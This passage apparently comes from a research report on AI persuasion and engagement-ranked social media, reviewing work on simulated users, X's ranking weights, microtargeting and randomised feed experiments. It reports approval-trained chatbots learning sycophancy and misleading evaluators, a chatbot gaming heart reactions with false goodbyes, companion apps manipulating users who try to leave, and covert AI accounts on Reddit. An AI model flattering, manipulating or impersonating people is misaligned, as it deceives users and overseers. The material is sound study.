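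### How well simulated users stand in for people

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all the controlled training experiments used simulated users. A system may learn to exploit quirks of these simulated users that real people don't share.

The laboratory games suggest that an adversary's influence depends heavily on how well its training simulation imitates people. In the two-square game, the adversary trained against a network built from records of 484 real players. It got this network to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time, so most of the effect carried over. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, a poorer imitation of people, it lost most of its influence when tested on the same network, which chose the target only 58.1% of the time.

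El and Zou also tested one of their results on people. Participants compared product descriptions written by the original Llama model and by the version trained with comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. This confirms that the sales pitches became more persuasive. The test did not measure whether the false claims helped persuade anyone, or whether disinformation would work as well on real voters and readers.

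If Williams and colleagues had run a live experiment instead of simulations, they would have had to encourage real people to take drugs. They defend the simulations by arguing that the result would occur even if only a small minority of users rewarded harmful advice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer was correct.

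This defence seems right about the learning process, because a chatbot trained on approval can find and exploit a small group of users. But it doesn't establish how many such users there are, or how long they would keep giving approval. The simulation ends when a traveller gives a thumbs-up, but a real traveller would later arrive at the airport without a ticket and might never use the service again.

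### Approval in public use

Meta has trained a chatbot using the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to messages from Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then using its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot by testing them on real users, collecting at least a million prompts for each.

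| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

About one message in 1,000 had received a heart before, so the 28% increase means roughly 0.28 extra hearts per 1,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

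The chatbot also started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The high-weight version sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This tendency was trained into a deployed system and changed people's behaviour, though only in how often they tapped a heart. Han and colleagues did not measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs or wellbeing. The case also shows that what a system learns depends heavily on the exact training signal. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but the training produced a chatbot that cut conversations short.

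OpenAI had a more serious failure with a similar signal. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering users and endorsing their ideas too readily. OpenAI's account the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were released together, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The usual tests missed the problem, and trials with a small share of users looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. As with the simulated chatbots, training seems to have taught the model to flatter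 users.

Unlike Meta's chatbot, some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, discourage people from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), studied replies to 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. About four in ten replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the people who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so companion chatbots do not have to use them.

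The study covered what the apps' chatbots wrote but not how the companies had built them. The clinging replies could come from training on engagement, from the companies' instructions, or from imitation of conversations in which people plead with each other to stay. The messages clearly work as manipulation, but we cannot tell from them whether any system had learned to seek longer conversations.

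Users' attachment to GPT-4o later helped to keep it available, an influence that nobody seems to have trained the model to seek. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some describing the older model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign by users to keep it. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised or encouraged these campaigns. Its users had grown attached to it, perhaps partly because training on approval had made it so agreeable.

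## How engagement-ranked platforms make people easier to influence

An agent trying to change what people do has to reach them, and it will do better if it can learn what they respond to. Large social media platforms already do both, because advertisers pay them for users' attention. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, so anything that makes influence easier strengthens that incentive. Platforms make influence easier even if Russell is wrong that feeds make people more predictable.

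### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine because it has published much of its code. In August 2026 it added the weights that its "For You" feed uses to rank posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens when a user opens the feed:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model picks others from the rest of the platform using the user's past behaviour.
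2. A ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It adjusts the scores. For example, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps only 75% of its score.
5. It selects 50 posts, removes any that fail a separate set of visibility checks, and shows 35 of them with ads in between.
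6. It records what the user does, which affects the next set of predictions and provides data for retraining the models.

The last step has the most effect on what the feed promotes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after an earlier release, explained that the models learn to rank posts from records of past engagement, which outsiders cannot get.

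Suppose the feed is comparing two posts for a user, Maya. One is a bicycle repair guide from an account she follows, and the other is a stranger's insult to the party she votes for. The weights below are X's, as listed in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release. The probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out most of the sixty predictions.

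| Maya's reaction | Weight | Guide: chance | Guide: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Replies | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copies the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.25% | −0.108 |
| Reports it | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.096 | | 0.199 |

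The insult comes from a stranger, so its score falls to 0.149, but it still ranks above the guide because Maya would probably argue with it. It ranks higher even though she is five times as likely to like the guide as the insult, and five times as likely to tap "not interested" on the insult as on the guide.

Each weight multiplies the chance that Maya will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X's engineers added a comment to correct them. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

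X has tried to fix the problem that replies cause. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry. In July, X had increased the weight on replies to friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. If Maya and the person who wrote the repair guide follow each other, the guide's score rises to 0.246 and it overtakes the insult. The insult's score doesn't change, so it could still come first on a day when her friends post little.

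These weights may already be out of date. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) reported two further changes in October 2026, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

The formula also has a short horizon. Its main terms concern how Maya reacts to the post in front of her, and none of the listed terms rewards the feed for making her angrier next month. The closest to a long-term reward is a weight of 4 for following the post's author, which affects what she sees later. Repeated retraining could still lengthen the horizon in practice.

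### What people engage with and what they say they want

Two audits compared Twitter's ranking with users' wishes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 Twitter users rate the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Users felt 0.17 SD worse about the other political side after reading the ranked posts.

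Users said they wanted to see posts like those in the ranked selection slightly more than posts like those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD overall. For political posts, however, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 SD. Users' decisions to follow angry accounts cannot explain this result, because the chronological feed contained only accounts they had chosen.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while the ranking favoured posts that clashed with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) gives a likely reason. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but people often replied to posts they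 disagreed with, and the feed appeared to learn more from replies than from reactions that were more common. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein could not say why. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the replies caused the mismatch, but the explanation fits the weights Twitter published in 2023, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.

Both audits took place before X changed how it treats friends' posts, so neither can confirm Bier's figure.

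Ranking posts by how much users say they want them also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's posts this way, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. In another experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking.

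The audits suggest that anyone who wants to be seen has a reason to provoke people. Provoking people helps an agent only if it needs attention rather than agreement. Maya's furious reply gives the stranger a wider audience, but she is no more likely to change her vote.

### Who gets what from the platform

A platform supplies four things useful for influence: users' attention, data about their behaviour, the means to run experiments, and accounts. Its ranking system has far more access to most of these than anyone outside the platform.

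| | Platform's ranking system | Paying advertiser | Outside AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Orders all the unpaid posts | Buys space between posts | Must earn views with its posts, or buy ads |
| Behavioural data | Records of what each user saw and did | Broad audience categories and totals for its own ads | Public posts, and reactions to its own posts |
| Experiments | Random tests on huge numbers of users | Random tests of its own ads | Different posts, with little control over who sees them |
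| Accounts | Decides which accounts people see | Usually a business account | Can open or buy accounts that look like ordinary people's |

The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platform companies tune feeds for longer sessions and more return visits because they can sell users' time to advertisers. Reddit, a site of discussion forums, earned $847 million of its $895 million revenue from ads in one quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

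An outside agent starts with no audience, but X gives newcomers a small chance to be seen. Its code can lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Being seen in the feed can also bring lasting followers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the ranking off.

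### Whether personal data makes a message more persuasive

X's ranking system uses each user's followed topics, mutual follows, IP address and record of posts already shown, according to X's notes on the code. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step that guesses the user's gender and gives the guess a confidence score. These data help the platform predict clicks and replies, but it is less clear whether they would help anyone change a person's mind.

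In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts compared messages tailored to each person with one good message for everyone. They gave GPT-4 details about some of their 8,587 participants, such as age and political affiliation, and had it write messages to suit them. The tailored messages increased support for a policy position by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

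Tailoring did better in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues. They tested political adverts in advance and showed each person the one that had worked best on similar people. In one of their studies, this was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, including showing everyone the best single advert. For example, if an alternative moved opinion by 2 points, tailoring would move it by at least 3.4. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and matching people on more than one characteristic added nothing.

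An agent may therefore gain little from a detailed file on every user. A single fact such as party or age can be enough, and people often reveal such facts in public. But neither study used anything like a platform's full records, and years of clicks may reveal weaknesses that a few survey answers do not.

### Testing many versions

Finding the best message for a group of people takes trial and error, which platforms have made easy. X's code can sort every pairing of a user and a post into one of 100 fixed groups and withhold posts from some groups, so engineers can compare the results.

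Suppose one headline gets clicks from 1% of viewers and another from 1.2%. A standard test needs about 43,500 viewers per headline to detect that difference reliably. A large platform could run the test in minutes. An advertiser paying $10 per 1,000 views would spend about $870. An agent whose posts each reach 500 people would need 87 posts per headline, and it couldn't be sure that the two groups of viewers were alike.

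Such an agent could test its messages on simulated readers instead, which worked well for El and Zou's sales pitches. It could also use the published code to simulate the feed to some extent. Antipov reports that the code includes the training code for X's model, artificial data, and a version of the model small enough to run elsewhere. An agent could use these to learn how the ranking works in general, but not how any real user would react.

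All these tests are limited by what they measure. Clicks are easy to count, but a headline that gets more clicks may not change more minds. A platform can see whether Maya replied to a post about a tax, but usually not whether she now supports the tax.

### Accounts that pass for people

Adverts are labelled, so readers know that someone paid for them and are suspicious. An agent that poses as an ordinary user avoids that suspicion. Ranking systems also give it a reason to use several accounts. On X, an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. Four accounts with one post each would avoid these reductions.

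Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive such accounts could be. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A person who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The accounts posed as people and sometimes invented personal histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. One version of the system wrote generic arguments, one imitated the forum's style, and one first guessed the person's age, gender and politics from their public posts.

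The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A version without personal details did almost as well, which is consistent with the survey experiments, where tailoring helped only modestly.

These numbers probably overstate what AI accounts could do elsewhere. People come to this forum to have their views challenged, and a delta records what they say at the time rather than what they believe a month later. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that nobody had deleted, and the results may have been different on the deleted posts. They also didn't test accounts that disclosed they were AI, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on hiding it.

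Nobody in the forum had agreed to take part in the study. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher. After the moderators complained, the researchers decided not to publish.

Fake support is also cheap. Novaknown found Reddit upvotes on sale for two cents each, and estimated that about 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. A chatbot might then present the post as what Reddit users recommend, so an agent could reach people who never visit the site. Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects a bot. But some bought votes don't count, because Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation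 Race* (2026).

Groups of accounts can also talk to one another to make it look as if many people agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that one operator could run thousands of AI accounts that keep lasting identities and memories and adjust their tactics as people respond. The paper forecasts this risk but does not measure it.

Coordinated accounts are common. In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Facebook and Instagram pages of European public broadcasters. They found political campaigns, commercial spam and hate speech posted by bots, with more coordinated activity about Iran than about any other topic. Simple scripts and paid staff can do all this, so the finding is not evidence that AI agents were pursuing goals of their own. The number of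 comments also doesn't show whether readers believed them.

Platforms can limit what such groups achieve. X applies 26 more visibility checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. Its ranking system counts a negative reaction only when the post appeared in the person's home feed, so if a group shares a link to a post and reports it together, those reports should have little effect on the post's ranking. They could still affect X's separate moderation systems.

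### Choice, distrust and competition

Some researchers doubt that engagement ranking makes people much easier to influence, because people choose much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. Ranking has some influence on these choices, as the activists who gained followers on X show, but many people were looking for such material anyway.

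People also distrust strangers online, and they may grow warier as they learn about fake accounts. Even a trusted source may achieve little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy, and those views moved by only 0.034 SD. Wariness also hurts honest agents, because a reader who suspects every unfamiliar account will also ignore the one with good evidence.

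Competition further weakens each party trying to influence people. If Maya sees 200 posts a day and a campaign places one of them, that post is half a percent of her feed, and the campaign's opponents may have as much. This is a good reason to doubt that an outside agent could easily change a country's politics, but it doesn't apply to the platform's own ranking system, which orders nearly everything she sees there.

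It also matters less to an agent that needs to influence only one person. A volunteer who maintains a little-known code library, for example, might get three comments a week about a proposed repair. An agent posing as three admirers could write all of them.

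## What experiments with social media feeds have found

A platform's ranking system chooses most of what its users see, so it is a good place to look for large-scale influence. Comparing people who use different feeds cannot measure that influence, because people choose their feeds. On X, for example, Gauthier and colleagues found that users who had turned the ranking off were older and more educated than those who had left it on, and more of them used X to follow serious news. Their feeds may therefore not be the cause of any political differences between the two groups. Users also influence their feeds through what they click on.

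Researchers avoid these problems by assigning feeds at random. If they toss a coin for each of 10,000 users, the two groups will be similar in age, education and politics, and in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

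### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Some of the largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the project, thought Meta had still set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. But he also called the studies rigorous, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

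In the best-known study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while other volunteers kept the ranked feed. The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw on Facebook.

| Share of what participants saw | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
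|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, and they spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. The volunteers were already heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

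In their own tests, platforms have consistently found that ranking holds people's attention. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Such differences last for months or years, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

The chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, opinions about issues, political knowledge or whether people said they had voted. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarisation, so any average effect on it was probably no bigger than that.

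Meta's academic partners tested two other changes in the same months, with similar results. In one study, a group of Facebook users stopped seeing reshared posts. They saw less than half as much political news as before and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The other study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users. This had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including candidate ratings and belief in false claims.

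UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* gives several possible reasons from the project's leaders: three months may have been too short, people had already been using these platforms for years, and they also get information from other places.

### Meta's emergency changes

Around the start of November, halfway through the 2020 study, Meta began making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these "break-glass" measures had altered the ranked feed the study used for comparison. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

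This could explain much of the difference in the table. Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, then without them such content would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed rather than 2.6%. That is only 22% less than in the chronological feed. The real correction may be smaller, because the measures were in place for only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

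Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have given different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. *Science*, which published the study, warned in a 2024 editorial that the measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal story reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

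The dispute is mostly about what people saw. It narrows the finding on attitudes, because an ordinary ranked feed might have affected people more than one that Meta had deliberately calmed, but it does not overturn that finding. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Meta has not published when most of the measures took effect or what each one did.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

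Gauthier and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment without X's help. At the time, users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

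This was in effect two experiments, because participants started with different settings. About 1,200 had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the ranked one. About 3,800 had been using the ranked feed, and roughly half of them switched to the chronological one. The table compares the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

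| Outcome | Turning the ranking on | Turning the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Overall index of conservative views | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
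| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Chance could easily account for every difference in the right-hand column, but it is unlikely to explain those in the left-hand column, except the last. The issues Republicans stress include inflation, immigration and crime. The index combines all the questions about policy and current events. The estimate of 0.12 SD is fairly rough, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

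The ranked feed moved people's views on matters in the news without changing which party they supported or how they felt about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are harder to shift in a few weeks. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, and Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations' share fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

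This is good evidence that a deployed ranking system changed opinions, but it does not show that the system was built to do so or had learned to. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A system that selects popular posts could favour activists over newspapers simply because activists get more reactions. The change in readers' views would then be a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results could also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

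### Why turning the ranking off may change so little

The proposed explanation for the lopsided result is that people keep following accounts that the ranking introduced. Suppose Ana turns the ranking on, sees a post she likes by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows the account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from accounts she follows.

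The data fit this explanation. People who turned the ranking on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. The researchers also compared all participants' chronological feeds, even for people who no longer used them. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the ranking on than in those of people who had left it off. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

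The same process could explain why the X and Meta results differ. Meta's volunteers in 2020 had already been using ranked feeds, many for years, and the ranking had probably helped them find some of the pages and groups they followed. A chronological feed would still show posts from those pages and groups. If so, the effect of removing ranking, which the Meta study measured, may be much smaller than the effect of introducing it.

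However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers could check the followed accounts of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed. With those people split into two groups, a difference of 3.7 percentage points comes to about ten people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual in ways that make them react more strongly to ranking. The difference between switching ranking on and switching it off remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but unmeasured traits could still explain it. The two studies also covered different companies in different years, and Meta had partly toned down its ranking in 2020. A more direct test would assign feeds at random to people who had just joined a platform.

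### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once. For example, seeing more political posts and fewer insults might shift attitudes in opposite directions. A more precise experiment changes only one kind of post.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and published in *Science* the following year. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the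 average participant's feed.

After three days with no changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down and 529 were in a test that added more of them. Each test had its own comparison group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
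| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The researchers calculate that Americans' affective polarisation normally takes about three years to change by this much. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in mood had faded by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

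These effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Surprisingly, a 23% rise in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% fall. Chance might explain this, or the added posts may have been more potent, since the researchers picked ones that agreed with the participant's own politics.

A longer experiment suggests that such effects do not necessarily keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of re-ranking Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on 9,386 people over six months. For example, one moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in how warmly people felt towards the two parties by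 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy towards the other side or knowledge of the news.

Six months of a modified feed moved people about as far as one week of re-ranking had, which was two degrees. If the effect had built up steadily, six months should have moved them dozens of degrees. The comparison is loose, because the rankings were different and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones.

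Some of a feed's influence may be on what people think others believe. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election, which compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with a feed designed to reduce extreme content. The engagement-based feed showed people more political posts and more moral outrage, and it made them worse at judging social norms, possibly because people who see mostly angry posts conclude that most people are angry.

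### Recommended videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested whether YouTube's recommendations change people's opinions. Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they showed some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations slanted towards one side of an issue. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy.

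This suggests that recommended videos are unlikely to convert viewers quickly. Slower effects remain possible, because participants watched only briefly and had no history on the site. They could not subscribe to a channel and see its videos for the next year, which is the kind of lasting change that Gauthier and colleagues think mattered on X. Stray and colleagues also caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to the feeds people use every day.

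### Votes and breaks from social media

The clearest evidence of a platform changing what people do offline, not just what they think, comes from the 2010 US congressional elections. On election day, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to announce that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. A smaller group saw the message without the pictures, and another saw no message.

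*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that the message with friends' pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. The direct effect was about one extra vote for every thousand people who saw the message, which is too small for most experiments to detect. The version without the pictures had no detectable effect on turnout, so the friends' pictures seem to have made the difference. Researchers found similar results in the 2012 presidential election.

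Here the platform deliberately tried to change a particular action and succeeded. But it asked people to do something most of them already approved of, and it left the choice of candidate to them. Persuading someone to vote against their own views would presumably be much harder.

Other researchers have paid people to leave social media temporarily, which removes the whole platform and not just its ranking. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They reported feeling slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about the news. Many also kept using Facebook less after the payments stopped, which suggests that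 their earlier use had partly been habit.

In the same experiment, leaving Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD, which is large compared with the effects of feed changes. However, about half of the reduction came from a question on whether people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Unsurprisingly, people who left Facebook had seen less news favouring their own side. Their feelings towards the two parties did not change significantly.

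A larger study in 2020 found smaller effects. As part of the Meta project, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, which would fit the conservative shift on X, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

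### Networks, years and chosen beliefs

Nearly all these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand scattered people while everyone else's stay the same, so they miss most of what happens when a change reaches whole groups of friends. In the voting experiment, including the effect on friends raised the estimate almost sixfold, from 60,000 votes to 340,000. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that interactions between people can also dampen an effect or even reverse it, so multiplying every result by six would not correct for what the experiments miss.

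Ranking also affects what people post. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage for all its users, politicians and journalists might write less of it, and every reader would see less of it. An experiment on 5,000 readers misses this effect because it gives writers no reason to change. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the 2020 study, and Stray and colleagues expect their own re-ranking would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted it.

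Effects that take years are just as hard to detect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short breaks from social media with an experiment that asks long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Small effects could also add up. A feed that shifted opinion by 0.02 SD every three months would have too small an effect for an experiment like Meta's to detect, yet it would move opinion by 0.8 SD in ten years if the shifts lasted and added up. The six-month re-ranking study gives some reason to doubt that effects accumulate so neatly, but nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

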